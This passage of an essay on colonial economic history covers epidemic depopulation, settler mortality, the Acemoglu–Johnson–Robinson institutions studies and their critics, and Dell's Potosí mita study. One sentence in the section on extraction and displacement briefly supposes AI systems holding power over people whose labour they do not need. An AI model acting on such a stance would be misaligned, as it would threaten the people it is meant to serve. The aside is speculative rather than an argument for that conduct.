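The epidemics are equally deadly in every row, but the population loss ranges from nearly everyone to less than a third. To fall by 90 percent, the population would have to shrink by about 0.2 percent a year even between epidemics. Growth of 2 percent a year is fast for a pre-industrial society, but British settlers in North America exceeded it for long periods.

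Colonial rule could affect both numbers in the formula. Forced labour that separates couples lowers the growth rate, g, and hunger and lack of nursing raise the share of people who die in each epidemic. With growth of 0.5 percent a year, if better conditions reduced that share from 30 to 20 percent, 41 percent of the population would remain after 90 years instead of 18 percent. Yet without any epidemics, the same growth would have made the population 57 percent larger. The deaths therefore can't be divided into a share for disease and a share for colonial rule, because the effect of each depends on the other.

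Jones also notes that a population shrinking by 2 or 3 percent a year, because deaths slightly exceed births, can lose nine-tenths of its people in about a century without any single catastrophe. He does not think this happened everywhere, since many witnesses describe sudden mass death. Active History's *In the Wake of Columbus* (2020) reports that sickness reached Guatemala five years before the Spaniards did, so colonial rule cannot have caused the first losses there. But it could have affected the decline over the next hundred years, when the population fell by 93.4 percent.

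*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, describes how war, slave raiding and the loss of land in North America killed people directly, and also left survivors hungry or drove them from their homes. Refugees and captives could carry infections to places that few Europeans had visited. Livi-Bacci considers civil war the main cause of Peru's population decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule.

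His best counterexample to a purely biological explanation is the Guaraní of Paraguay, whose numbers grew despite repeated epidemics. Many lived in Jesuit missions, which shielded them from slave raiders and from most settlers' demands for labour. People there married young and had many children. The missions had about 140,000 inhabitants in the early 1730s, lost nearly half to disease, hunger and conflict within a decade, and then began to grow again. Crowding in the mission towns probably helped the epidemics spread, but the survivors could raise families.

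Losses also varied widely within the same empire. Jones cites the geographer Linda Newson's figures for Peru, where the original population was 58 times the surviving one on the coast (a 98 percent loss) but only 3.4 times in the highlands (a 71 percent loss). Newson's *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* reports a ratio for central Mexico of 26 to 1 on the coast between 1532 and 1608, compared with 13.2 to 1 on the plateau.

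Jones thinks social conditions are the most likely reason for such differences. They may explain much of the variation, but altitude also affects disease. Malaria, which probably came with Europeans and Africans, spreads easily in warm lowlands and poorly in cold mountains. Highland towns were also often farther from the ports where new infections arrived. Coastal people may have died at higher rates partly because they lived where malaria could spread, regardless of what the Spaniards demanded of them.

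## Settler deaths in West Africa and colonial institutions

New diseases killed mostly the existing inhabitants of the Americas, but on the West African coast local diseases killed the newcomers. British philanthropists founded a small colony in Sierra Leone in 1787, and 46 percent of its European settlers died in the first year. The Sierra Leone Company tried again in 1792 and lost 72 percent of its Europeans in a year. In May 1805 the Scottish explorer Mungo Park left the Gambia for the Niger River. On the way there, 87 percent of the Europeans in his party died, and none survived the whole expedition.

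Acemoglu and colleagues took these figures from the historian Philip Curtin, who attributed about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics to malaria and yellow fever. Mosquitoes carry both diseases, and in parts of West Africa a person could receive several hundred infectious malaria bites a year. Adults arriving from Europe had none of the protection that most local adults had. Local children caught malaria soon after birth and many died of it, but those who lived past about five usually had enough resistance that later infections did them little harm. Many also inherited some protection, for example from the sickle-cell trait. Yellow fever is usually mild in children and leaves survivors immune for life, so most adults who had grown up with it were safe.

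People gained most of their immunity by growing up in a particular area. Malaria strains differ from place to place, and the African labourers whom colonial governments later moved to other regions also died in large numbers.

Europeans knew that West Africa was deadly to them well before they understood why. In 1768 the naval physician James Lind advised Britain to keep its West African garrisons as small as possible and house them on old ships anchored offshore. When Britain lost its American colonies and needed somewhere else to send convicts, a parliamentary committee considered an island in the Gambia River. The committee decided that the death rate would be too high even for convicts, and the government sent them to Australia.

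### Disease as a barrier to conquest

Comparisons with other regions help to separate the effect of disease from that of strong West African states. Ethiopia shows that a strong state could keep Europeans out without the help of disease. Its highland climate was fairly healthy, and a British force that marched to the emperor's fortress at Magdala in 1868 lost few men to disease. Britain then withdrew, and when Italy invaded in 1896, Ethiopia defeated it and stayed independent. In the Caribbean islands, malaria and yellow fever killed many Europeans, and few native people remained to resist settlement. Settlers kept coming because sugar made some of them very rich, so disease alone didn't keep Europeans out where the profits were large.

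Britain conquered India despite its deadly diseases and large states. By Curtin's figures, British soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year. Indian soldiers serving beside them died at a rate of 11 to 13 per 1,000, slightly lower than the rate for British troops at home. The East India Company used mostly Indian soldiers. It could recruit and pay them because the Mughal Empire was breaking up and the Company had gained control of Bengal's taxes. Disease made European soldiers scarce and expensive, but this mattered much less to an invader who could hire local ones.

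In West Africa, Europeans had less reason to build such an army. African rulers and merchants already sold them gold and enslaved people at the coast, and many coastal states had acquired firearms through this trade.

Quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, made West Africa less deadly for Europeans. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger lost about a third of its Europeans. In 1854 the naval surgeon William Baikie took another ship up the river, gave his crew quinine every day, and brought all the Europeans back alive. The main conquest of the interior began some thirty years later, so quinine can't have been sufficient. By then Europeans also had breech-loading rifles and machine guns, competed with one another for territory, and led armies made up largely of African soldiers.

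Europeans had not solved the problem of disease either. Quinine does nothing against yellow fever, which killed 49 percent of a French force in what is now Mali in two months of 1878. France conquered the region over the next two decades anyway. In 1895 malaria killed far more French soldiers in Madagascar than the enemy did, but France still took the island. By the time doctors confirmed, between 1897 and 1900, that mosquitoes carry malaria and yellow fever, Europeans had already claimed nearly all of Africa.

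### From settler deaths to present institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the 2001 study by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, argues that once Europeans were in control, they moved in large numbers to colonies where they expected to survive. Settlers demanded the rights they had at home. In Australia, for example, former convicts pressed for jury trials and elected representatives, and Britain eventually granted both. In colonies with few settlers, officials faced much less pressure and set up governments to extract gold, crops or taxes. By one estimate, Africans in the Belgian Congo paid close to 60 percent of their income in tax during the 1920s and 1930s.

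Settlers could affect policy, as a comparison of two British colonies shows. Ghana's government held down the price paid to African cocoa farmers, while Kenya's government supported the price of grain grown by European settlers.

The next step in the argument is that these early institutions lasted after independence. Courts and limits on government are expensive to build, so a ruler who inherits an extractive state has little reason to pay for them. Colonial governments had often left daily administration to a small local elite, and when fewer people share the revenue, each gains more by keeping the system. Where many people have invested under secure property laws, they have a reason to defend those laws.

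Acemoglu and colleagues checked each step of their argument against data. In 1900, people of European descent made up an average of 32 percent of the population in the quarter of colonies with the lowest settler mortality, and 0.5 percent in the quarter with the highest. Differences in European settlement accounted for about half of the variation in institutions in 1900, but those early institutions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the modern measure of institutions.

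The measure of institutions in 1900 also exaggerates the contrast, because the study gave any country that was still a colony the lowest score. As an alternative, the study scored the limits on each country's ruler in its first year of independence. These scores do not fall steadily as settler mortality rises, averaging 4.8, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.4 on a scale of 1 to 7 from the healthiest quarter of countries to the deadliest. After allowing for the very different periods in which countries became independent, the study still found that stronger early limits on rulers predicted better institutions today. But the averages make it doubtful that the deadliest colonies simply began independence with the weakest limits on their rulers.

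### Using settler deaths to estimate a cause

Countries that protect property are richer, but this doesn't prove that protection made them rich. A rich country can afford better courts, and some other cause, such as education, might improve both courts and incomes. Experts who rate institutions may also give a country a better score because they know it is rich.

An instrumental variable is a way around these problems. The researcher looks for something that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way. If settler deaths two centuries ago affect income today only through institutions, then income differences that follow settler deaths must come from institutions. The study expresses this in two equations. For each country i, the first stage is:

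Rᵢ = ζ + β log Mᵢ + Xᵢ′δ + vᵢ

The second stage is:

log yᵢ = μ + α Rᵢ + Xᵢ′γ + εᵢ

Here M is settler mortality, and R is a score from 0 to 10 for how safe foreign investors were from government seizure, averaged over 1985 to 1995. Income per person in 1995 is y, and X stands for any other factors included, such as latitude. The constants are ζ and μ, and v and ε are whatever the equations leave unexplained. The first equation is used to predict R from M, and the predicted R is then used in the second to estimate α, the effect of institutions on income.

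The sample has 64 former colonies. Mortality runs from 8.55 deaths per 1,000 a year in Australia and New Zealand to 2,940 in Mali. A rate can exceed 1,000 because it assumes a force in which everyone who dies is replaced. In the simplest version, β is −0.61, with a standard error of 0.13, and mortality alone accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the property score. The estimate of α is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16.

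With a single instrument and no other factors, α equals the effect of mortality on income divided by its effect on institutions. By these estimates, a colony with twice the settler mortality of another has a property score 0.423 points lower. Its log income is 0.397 lower, which means its people are about a third poorer. Dividing 0.397 by 0.423 gives an α of 0.94.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with Nigeria and Chile, which scored about 5.6 and 7.8 for the protection of property. They calculate that if Nigeria had Chile's institutions, its income could increase as much as sevenfold in the long run. Chile was actually more than eleven times as rich as Nigeria. They call the sevenfold figure an upper bound, because part of the difference in scores may be measurement error. An ordinary regression without the instrument gives an α of 0.52, which would imply only about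 a twofold increase.

The instrument raises the estimate, which is odd because researchers usually worry that a simple comparison overstates the importance of institutions. The study's explanation is that a single score measures institutions badly, and such errors pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. That could be right, but the result depends heavily on Africa. Without the African countries, α falls to 0.58, close to the ordinary estimate. Within Africa alone, mortality is a much weaker predictor of the property score, and the effect on income is no longer statistically significant. The study therefore does little to explain why one West African country is richer than another.

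### Disease, skills and the assumption behind the method

The estimate of α is valid only if settler deaths have no connection with present income except through institutions. Malaria threatens that assumption because it killed settlers and still makes people ill. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that it does much less harm to adults who grew up with it, and they cite the low death rates of Indian soldiers as evidence. When they added present-day malaria to the equations, α fell to 0.69 but remained significant, and malaria did not have a significant effect. They also replaced settler mortality with a record of where yellow fever had once occurred, which gave an α of 0.91. Yellow fever has largely disappeared, so it can hardly explain poverty today.

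In *Institutions and Geography* (2001), McArthur and Sachs accepted that institutions matter but found that malaria and life expectancy were also strongly linked to income. They thought the 2001 study by Acemoglu and colleagues had missed this because its sample of former colonies was small and covered too narrow a range of places. Acemoglu and colleagues replied that the result depended on adding Britain and France. They had a good reason to leave the two countries out, since the death rate of British soldiers in Britain cannot explain how Britain got its institutions. But because the result changes with the inclusion of two countries, it is not strong evidence for either side.

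Later evidence makes it harder to dismiss malaria as a direct cause of low incomes. The economist Hoyt Bleakley studied campaigns against the disease in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and found that people who escaped it as children earned more as adults. Malaria may therefore lower incomes by making children ill as well as by having kept settlers away, and the method would attribute both effects to institutions. Controlling for malaria does not fully solve the problem, because poor governments are also worse at getting rid of it.

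In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected that low settler mortality could make a country rich through skills even if its property laws had little effect, because settlers brought their education and skills with them and built schools. When they used settler mortality and the origin of each country's legal system as instruments, years of schooling predicted income and limits on the executive did not.

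The 2001 study controlled for the share of the population with European ancestry to account for what settlers brought with them, and the result changed little. But ancestry is a poor measure of schooling. Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego later replied to Glaeser's argument by using the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century to predict schooling. They found that institutions still had a large effect and schooling a more modest one. But missionaries chose where to go and may have changed more than education, so this instrument also requires a strong assumption.

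Easterly and Levine (2012), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, collected figures on how many Europeans lived in each colony early on. They found that colonies that had more Europeans are richer today, even where Europeans were a very small minority. If small numbers of Europeans had mainly brought extractive rule, colonies with a few should have done worse than those with almost none. Easterly and Levine think the skills and technology Europeans brought more than made up for the harm from extractive rule. But Europeans may have gone to places with better prospects, so the correlation does not show that their arrival helped.

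A large part of the original argument holds despite these objections. Places where Europeans could settle did become richer on average. But settlers brought laws, skills and trading connections at the same time, and a single measure of soldiers' deaths cannot separate their effects.

### Disputed death rates

In a 2012 comment in the American Economic Review, David Albouy checked the sources for the mortality figures and found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 a rate from elsewhere, usually because they judged the disease environment to be similar.

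Mali shows how much could depend on such judgements. Curtin reported several death rates for French campaigns in western Mali. Acemoglu and colleagues gave Mali the rate of 2,940, from the yellow fever outbreak of 1878. They gave Niger a rate of 400, from campaigns in the same area a few years later, and used another rate from the area, 280, for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda. Albouy thinks they misread colonial names for Mali that had once covered larger territories. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that "French Soudan" could refer to much of western and central Africa, and that they had explained their use of the term. That might justify the label, but it doesn't make soldiers' deaths in western Mali a good estimate for Uganda, on the other side of the continent.

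For 16 Latin American countries, including Chile, the settler death rates came from deaths among Catholic bishops. The original records contained 19 deaths across three climate zones. Bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, so Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the rate for French troops in Mexico in 1862 and 1863. This made Chile look more than four times as deadly as the United States. Albouy notes that the bishops died at rates not much higher than in Europe.

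He also objects that the study mixes different groups of people. Some rates are for soldiers in barracks, others for soldiers on campaign with worse food, water and shelter, and a few for African labourers whom colonial governments had forced to move. For the Congo, the study used the labourers' highest recorded rate, 240, although their average was 100. Indonesia has a rate of 170 and neighbouring Malaysia 17.7, but Curtin attributed the Indonesian figure to a war in Java. Campaign rates appear more often for countries that are now poor, which makes the data fit the hypothesis better even if those countries' climates were no deadlier.

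The American rate of 15 also dates from long after settlement began. It comes from soldiers in the northern states between 1829 and 1838. In an earlier draft, Albouy cites an estimate of 283 for Jamestown, the first permanent English settlement in North America, in the years up to 1624. Most of those settlers died of dysentery and typhoid, which cleaner water could have prevented. The low rate two centuries later may therefore be partly a result of successful settlement, but the argument works only if it is a cause.

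Correcting for these problems weakened the first stage. The table gives the estimates of β without controlling for other factors such as latitude. As a rough rule, one can rule out zero only if an estimate is at least about twice its standard error.

| Mortality data | Countries | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, allowing for shared rates | 64 | −0.61 | 0.17 |
| Only rates from within the country | 28 | −0.59 | 0.19 |
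| Original, allowing for campaigns and labourers | 64 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both changes | 28 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Both changes, with newer data | 34 | −0.41 | 0.20 |
| Original, with no rate above 250 | 64 | −0.94 | 0.18 |

With both changes, adding latitude or continent made β even smaller and far from statistically significant. The method divides by β, so if β might be zero, the effect of institutions could be almost any size. Many of Albouy's confidence intervals for α therefore have no upper or lower limit.

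Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of their sample even though doctors, armies and life insurers had published plenty of information about those places. They agreed that some of their highest rates were unrepresentative, and proposed capping rates at 250, which Alexander Tulloch, a leading army statistician of the time, had given as the highest rate in the most unhealthy part of the world. The last row of the table shows the result. They report similar results with caps of 100, 350 or 400.

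In the version published in 2012, Acemoglu and colleagues also argued that Albouy had misclassified campaigns in at least ten cases. They said that soldiers did much the same things on most colonial expeditions as at other times, and that some travelled comfortably by steamer. But Curtin himself wrote that troops in barracks were much healthier than troops on campaign, so Albouy had good reason to separate the two, even if the records make it hard to do so consistently.

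They also pointed out that Albouy's smallest sample depends heavily on the Gambia, which has a mortality rate of 1,470 and a property score above Chile's, although its army overthrew an elected government in 1994. The relationship holds in the other 27 countries when the Gambia is excluded, and in all 28 with mortality capped at 250. They concede that it is less secure in this sample when Albouy's indicator for campaigns is also included.

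The cap makes the results more stable, but it also assigns the same rate to the fifteen countries in the original sample with rates above 250, all of them African. Albouy calls the cap arbitrary and says it removes much of the variation within Africa, so doubtful differences elsewhere, such as the one between Argentina and the United States, count for more. But the cap makes sense if the question is whether people were willing to move, because someone who would refuse to go where a quarter of newcomers die each year would hardly care whether the rate was 250 or 2,000.

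Raphael Auer (2007) tried to avoid the disputed records by predicting mortality from a geographic model of disease. This reduces the effect of errors in the old figures, but it also ties the instrument more closely to climate, which may affect income in other ways.

The broad contrast between places where Europeans could expect to live and places where many would soon die still holds after the dispute, but the precise size of the effect is uncertain. Even with all 64 original rates, Acemoglu and colleagues could not put an upper limit on α when they controlled for both latitude and continent, although they could once they applied the cap.

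### The 2024 prize and what the study leaves out

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the 2024 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in *They provided an explanation for why some countries are rich and others poor*, described settler mortality as one factor among several. It gave at least as much weight to a colony's population density, which the three economists had studied in 2002. It also credited them with uncovering "a clear chain of causality", a stronger claim than the evidence from settler deaths can support on its own.

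The study's influence does not depend on its exact estimates. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024), two economists who reviewed the work after the prize, credit it with moving economics towards questions about long-run history. Many researchers have since studied the effects of particular colonial policies within a single country, where places differ in fewer other ways.

None of this work on income explains who conquered whom. The 2001 sample omits Japan and Thailand, which Europeans never colonised, so it cannot show whether high settler mortality helped a society stay independent. It does include Ethiopia, which Italy occupied only from 1936 to 1941.

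In West Africa, disease also affected how long colonial rule lasted, which the study does not measure separately. Disease helped keep Europeans out of the interior, and they governed most of it for only sixty to eighty years, compared with nearly three centuries in Peru. But it did not protect people there from the slave trade. For much of the time before colonial rule, Europeans at the coast bought captives whom African traders brought from inland. Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries from which traders took the most people tend to be the poorest today.

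## Forced labour at Potosí and the reversal of fortune

Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire. In the 1550s, a few years after the discovery, mine owners could still hire free workers. Epidemics then killed so many people that labour became scarce and wages rose. In 1573 Francisco de Toledo, the Spanish viceroy of Peru, started drafting men to work in the mines.

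This draft, the mita, lasted until 1812. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) describes how it worked and tests whether it still affects the places that had to supply the men. More than 200 indigenous communities had to keep one-seventh of their adult men at the mines. The quotas came to 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica in Peru, where the crown owned the mercury mines that supplied the silver refiners. A man was supposed to serve one year in seven. Some travelled 1,000 kilometres each way to work at altitudes above 4,000 metres. The pay was far too low to live on, so workers' communities had to help support them.

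Indigenous leaders had to deliver the men or pay enough silver to hire replacements. A man who ran away lost his land and his community. Elsewhere he had to pay extra tax as an outsider or attach himself to a hacienda, an estate with its own resident workers. By 1689 the ratio of men to women was 22 percent lower in the drafted districts than in nearby exempt ones.

The Spaniards took the word "mita" from the Incas, along with the principle that communities owed the state labour in turns. Under the Incas, nearly every married man in the empire worked for the state for several months a year, mostly on farms near home. Toledo's draft applied only to some districts and sent men far away to produce silver. Dell argues that the Spaniards chose those districts independently of the Inca system. Otherwise, a difference between drafted and exempt places today might have started under the Incas.

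### Comparing the two sides of a boundary

Officials drafted men from districts near the mines and high in the mountains, because they believed only highlanders could survive the work. A comparison of all drafted districts with all exempt ones would therefore partly reflect differences between mountains and lowlands. Dell studied only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru that cuts across the highlands, where elevation and the share of indigenous households are similar on both sides.

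Her method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just on either side of a cut-off that determines who receives some treatment. Incomes may change gradually across a region, for example with distance from a city, but such gradual changes should not produce a sudden jump exactly at the old boundary. If nothing else changes abruptly there, a jump is evidence that the draft had an effect. In simplified form, her equation for household consumption is:

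log consumption = a + γ(drafted) + b(elevation, slope, household members) + f(location) + error

"Drafted" is 1 for a district inside the boundary and 0 for one outside. The function f allows consumption to vary smoothly with location, and γ measures the jump. Dell tried three versions of f, with these results for districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary (standard errors in brackets):

| Location measured by | Effect on log consumption, 2001 | Effect on stunting, 2005, in percentage points |
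|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −0.33 (0.22) | 8.7 (4.8) |
| Distance to Potosí | −0.33 (0.10) | 7.8 (2.4) |
| Distance to the boundary | −0.22 (0.09) | 6.4 (2.3) |

These figures mean that consumption is 20 to 28 percent lower inside the boundary. Dell summarises the effect across all her samples as about 25 percent lower consumption and about 6 percentage points more stunting (being unusually short for one's age), in a region where 40 percent of children are stunted. In the most flexible version, which uses latitude and longitude, the consumption estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The consumption survey covered only 1,013 households in 52 districts. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from the heights of about 100,000 schoolchildren.

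Tax assessments from 1572, the year before the draft began, show no significant difference in what officials thought people on each side could pay. Dell also left out the Cusco metropolitan area, the former Inca capital, where most districts were exempt and people are relatively prosperous. Including it would have made the draft look even more harmful.

The exempt districts were also under Spanish rule, and they had many more haciendas, whose owners controlled the people living on them. MIT News's description of these districts as "the places where workers were left alone" is therefore misleading. The 25 percent is the effect of the draft compared with another colonial system, not with independence.

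The local effect also cannot explain much of why Peru is poorer than the United States. The drafted districts hold 17 percent of Peru's population. Reversing a 25 percent loss would raise consumption there by a third, and national consumption by at most about 6 percent. The draft may also have harmed the rest of the country, but a comparison of neighbouring districts would not detect that.

### How an abolished draft could still matter

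Dell's explanation for the lasting effect starts with land. Hacienda owners did not want to give up their workers for a year, so the colonial government discouraged haciendas in drafted districts and protected communal land there. In 1689 these districts averaged one hacienda each, about eleven fewer than Dell estimates they would have had without the draft. By 1940 the gap had narrowed but not closed.

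Communal land gave these communities some protection while Spain needed their labour. Peru abolished communal ownership in 1821, soon after the draft ended, but did not give peasants enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners could use one court procedure to claim peasants' land as abandoned. Others used violence to make peasants sign bills of sale. Rebellions followed in the 1910s and 1920s, and in some drafted districts banditry and cattle theft continued for decades.

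Large landowners in the exempt districts had been secure since the seventeenth century, and they successfully lobbied the government for roads. These roads remained after a land reform broke up the haciendas in the 1970s. Paved roads now reach 40 percent of the exempt districts but only 18 percent of the drafted ones. Farmers in the drafted districts are also 7 to 22 percentage points less likely to sell any of their crops, depending on the version of the equation. The boundary comparison shows differences in haciendas, roads and crop sales, but Dell's claim that the haciendas led to the roads depends on historical accounts.

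Migration may also explain part of the gap. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, argue that the surnames in a community stay much the same unless people move. They found 47 percent fewer surnames in drafted districts than in exempt ones, which fits the records of men fleeing the draft. If those who fled were unusually healthy or skilled and passed these advantages on, the present difference partly reflects who left. Dell considered this possible but lacked the data to test it.

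Dell's findings fit the general claim that forced labour can leave a place poor long after it ends. They don't fit the simplest version, in which the extractive institution survives, because the labour draft ended and much of the later harm depended on a decision that independent Peru made about land. Large estates, which economists often blame for Latin America's poverty, seem to have done less damage here than the alternative. Dell claims only that landowners shielded their workers from a state that took even more, not that they meant to help anyone.

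### Rich places that became poor

In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) looked for the effects of colonial institutions across many countries. They reported that the former European colonies that were richer in 1500 are generally poorer today. The Aztec, Inca and Mughal empires were among the richest societies of their time, while the lands that became the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had few towns or none.

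Nobody measured income in 1500, so "Reversal of Fortune" uses two substitutes. The first is urbanisation, the share of the population living in towns of at least 5,000 people, on the reasoning that a large town needs farmers with a surplus and some way to transport it. The paper has this figure for 41 former colonies. The second is the number of people per square kilometre of arable land, which it has for 91 former colonies.

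A colony that was 10 percentage points less urbanised than another in 1500 is now, on average, about twice as rich. For example, an estimated 9.2 percent of Guatemala's people lived in towns in 1500, while Uruguay had no towns. Acemoglu and colleagues used the usual relationship between urbanisation and income to calculate that Guatemala was then about 42 percent richer than Uruguay. Their model predicts that Uruguay should now be 105 percent richer than Guatemala, which is close to the actual gap.

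The results for population density are similar. Bolivia was seven times as densely populated as Argentina, and "Reversal of Fortune" says its estimate implies that Argentina should now be three times as rich. But the paper's coefficient of −0.38 predicts a ratio of 7^0.38, or about 2.1.

The pattern does not depend entirely on the four rich settler countries. When Acemoglu and colleagues left these out, the effect of urbanisation fell by about two-fifths and became only marginally significant, while the effect of population density remained strong. They found no reversal among countries that Europeans never colonised, where places with more towns in 1500 tend to be richer today.

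The less urban colonies in the Americas overtook the more urban ones between about 1750 and 1850, too long after the conquests for plunder or epidemics to have directly caused the reversal. In 1750 India still produced more industrial goods per person than the future United States. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that institutions began to matter much more once industry offered large returns to people who could invest safely.

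Population density is a doubtful measure of wealth, because a crowded country can also be poor. When Acemoglu and colleagues included density and urbanisation together, only density still predicted present income. They suggest that errors in the urbanisation figures may partly explain this. The result is better evidence that crowded places became poor than that rich places did. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) challenges both measures. Using alternative urbanisation figures that cover more places, it finds a weak positive relationship between early urbanisation and present income, which is not statistically significant. It also argues that the density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land.

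The reversal also applies to places, not to the people who lived in them. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman showed in 2014 that it disappears if one traces the ancestors of each country's present population. People whose ancestors came from more developed places in 1500 tend to be richer now, wherever they live. Settlers may have brought useful skills with them, or they may have written laws in their own favour. Acemoglu and colleagues had reported in 2002 that the racial make-up of present populations did not account for the reversal, but ancestral development is a different measure, and the 2014 result makes it harder to explain the reversal by institutions alone.

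### Extraction and displacement

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what Europeans could gain in each place. A dense population could supply forced labour, and its rulers often already had a tax or tribute system that Europeans could take over. Where there were few people to exploit, Europeans had more reason to farm the land themselves, and settlers wanted rules that protected their own property. Disease also affected whether Europeans settled, as their 2001 study of settler deaths had argued.

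Spain's first attempt to settle at Buenos Aires, in 1536, shows the effect of population density within a single region. The people nearby were few and mobile, and the Spaniards could not force enough of them to grow food. The Spaniards began to starve, abandoned the town and moved up the river to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, where more people lived, and enslaved them. When Spain later colonised Argentina, a higher proportion of the population were European settlers and there was little forced labour.

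English investors in Virginia had also hoped to live off the local people. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nations fail due to institutional corruption, not geography, says James Robinson*, they could neither subdue them nor force their own colonists to work on harsh terms. So they offered the colonists land and, in 1619, an assembly in which adult men had a say. The land came from the Powhatan, who had no say in the assembly. The first recorded enslaved Africans reached Virginia later that summer.

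Sachs (2012), in *Reply to Acemoglu and Robinson's Response to my Book Review*, objects that settlers did not necessarily bring good institutions. In the US South they built a society on slavery, although about 1.3 million white settlers lived there by 1790. He adds that settlers in all four rich settler countries took indigenous peoples' land by mass violence. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that much of the native population of such places did not survive colonialism. But their term "institutions of private property" fits these colonies badly, because settlers usually had to seize other people's property before they had secure property of their own.

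For the people already living there, the two kinds of colony differed in whether the colonisers had a reason to keep them alive, not in whether the institutions were good or bad. Spain had some reason, because it depended on Andean labour. Officials remembered how earlier mining in the Caribbean had destroyed the population, and Toledo sent inspectors to work out how much tribute communities could pay and still feed themselves. Settlers who wanted land had no such reason, and often gained when the inhabitants died or left.

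About two-thirds of households near Dell's boundary still speak mainly an indigenous language, while Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up less than 4 percent of Australia's population. Part of the reason is that Australia had so few people in 1500 that large-scale immigration would have made them a minority even without any killing.

Being useful was also weak protection, and it did not save the Taíno of Hispaniola, whom settlers hoped to replace with enslaved Africans. A population is safer if its rulers need its labour for a long time and cannot easily replace it, but AI systems might not meet this condition. In the Caribbean, sugar kept forced labour profitable after most of the original inhabitants had died, so extraction did not require a dense local population either.

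### The 2012 exchange

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012) brought this research to a general audience and drew critical reviews from Diamond and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Acemoglu and Robinson cited the reversal and also argued that medicine had greatly lengthened lives in many poor countries since the 1940s without speeding up growth. They would have expected faster growth if disease were a main cause of poverty. Diamond replied that tropical disease also keeps women out of paid work, because they spend years caring for sick babies or having more children to replace those who die. Sachs cites later work in which a small change in the assumed delay between longer lives and higher incomes reversed the finding about growth.

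They also disagreed about minerals. Acemoglu and Robinson pointed out that diamonds have harmed Sierra Leone and Angola but helped Botswana, and concluded that institutions must make the difference. Diamond replied that diamonds and oil encourage corruption and civil war more than iron or timber do. Both can be right, because a resource can make corruption more likely without making it certain.

Diamond conceded that the timing of early farming does not explain differences in wealth within Eurasia. His stronger objection was that Acemoglu and Robinson do not explain where good institutions come from. He says their book mostly describes particular events that pushed countries one way or another, as if institutions had appeared at random. They replied that historical processes systematically explain the differences in institutions, although geography and disease had sometimes influenced those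 processes.

Sachs accepts that institutions matter and that colonial rule did great economic harm, but he rejects the argument based on the reversal of fortune. Several Persian Gulf states were fishing villages 150 years ago and are now rich. Their oil was already there, but nobody had found it, and the engines that use it did not exist. Similarly, North America's coal, iron ore and farmland became far more valuable once people had the technology and crops to use them.

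Acemoglu and colleagues had considered this kind of argument in 2002. They distinguished two versions of the geographic theory, which one can write in simplified form as:

income = a + b(geography) + error

income = a + b(geography) + c(geography × technology) + error

The reversal counts against the first version of the geography explanation, in which the same advantages keep the same places ahead. In the second version, new technology can change which places have the advantage. "Reversal of Fortune" argues against this version because the reversal remained after climate, coal and other resources were added to the equations, and because about a hundred countries have coal. But the paper recorded only whether a country had coal, not how much it had or how cheaply people could mine and transport it. That test is too crude to rule out Sachs's explanation, and the timing of industrialisation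 fits both his explanation and the paper's.

Acemoglu and Robinson also compare neighbours such as North and South Korea, or the two halves of Nogales, a town on the US-Mexico border. Sachs agrees that politics explains most of the difference between the Koreas, but says this reveals little about the difference between Mali and Britain. Comparing two places with the same geography cannot show how much geography matters.

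The two sides also disagree about how simple a theory should be. Acemoglu and Robinson had told Sachs that a framework with 17 important factors is not a framework, and Robinson told Harvard Magazine that simple frameworks help to organise thinking. Sachs replied that only evidence can decide how many causes matter. He also thinks their theory underrates political change. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed 29 percent of countries as free in 1973 and 45 percent in 2012, so the politics that colonial rulers left behind have not lasted in many countries.

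### Institutions as a result of geography

Geography helped determine which institutions Europeans set up, so the reversal does not show that the two are alternative explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves name disease and land suitable for sugar as influences on those institutions. Population density, their main explanation for the reversal, also depended partly on crops and soils, which is where Diamond's argument begins. This weakens Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that geography has no significant effect on prosperity after controlling for institutions. If geography affects income mainly by shaping institutions, controlling for them hides most of its influence.

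But geography did not determine the institutions. Good farmland helped the Andes support a large population, and that became a disadvantage only after conquerors arrived who could profit from forcing people to work. Dell's boundary shows the influence of both geography and institutions. Toledo drew it according to altitude and distance from the mines, but along the stretch she studied, the land was similar on both sides, and people had very different histories because of which side they lived on.

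## Portuguese conquest without epidemics in the Indian Ocean

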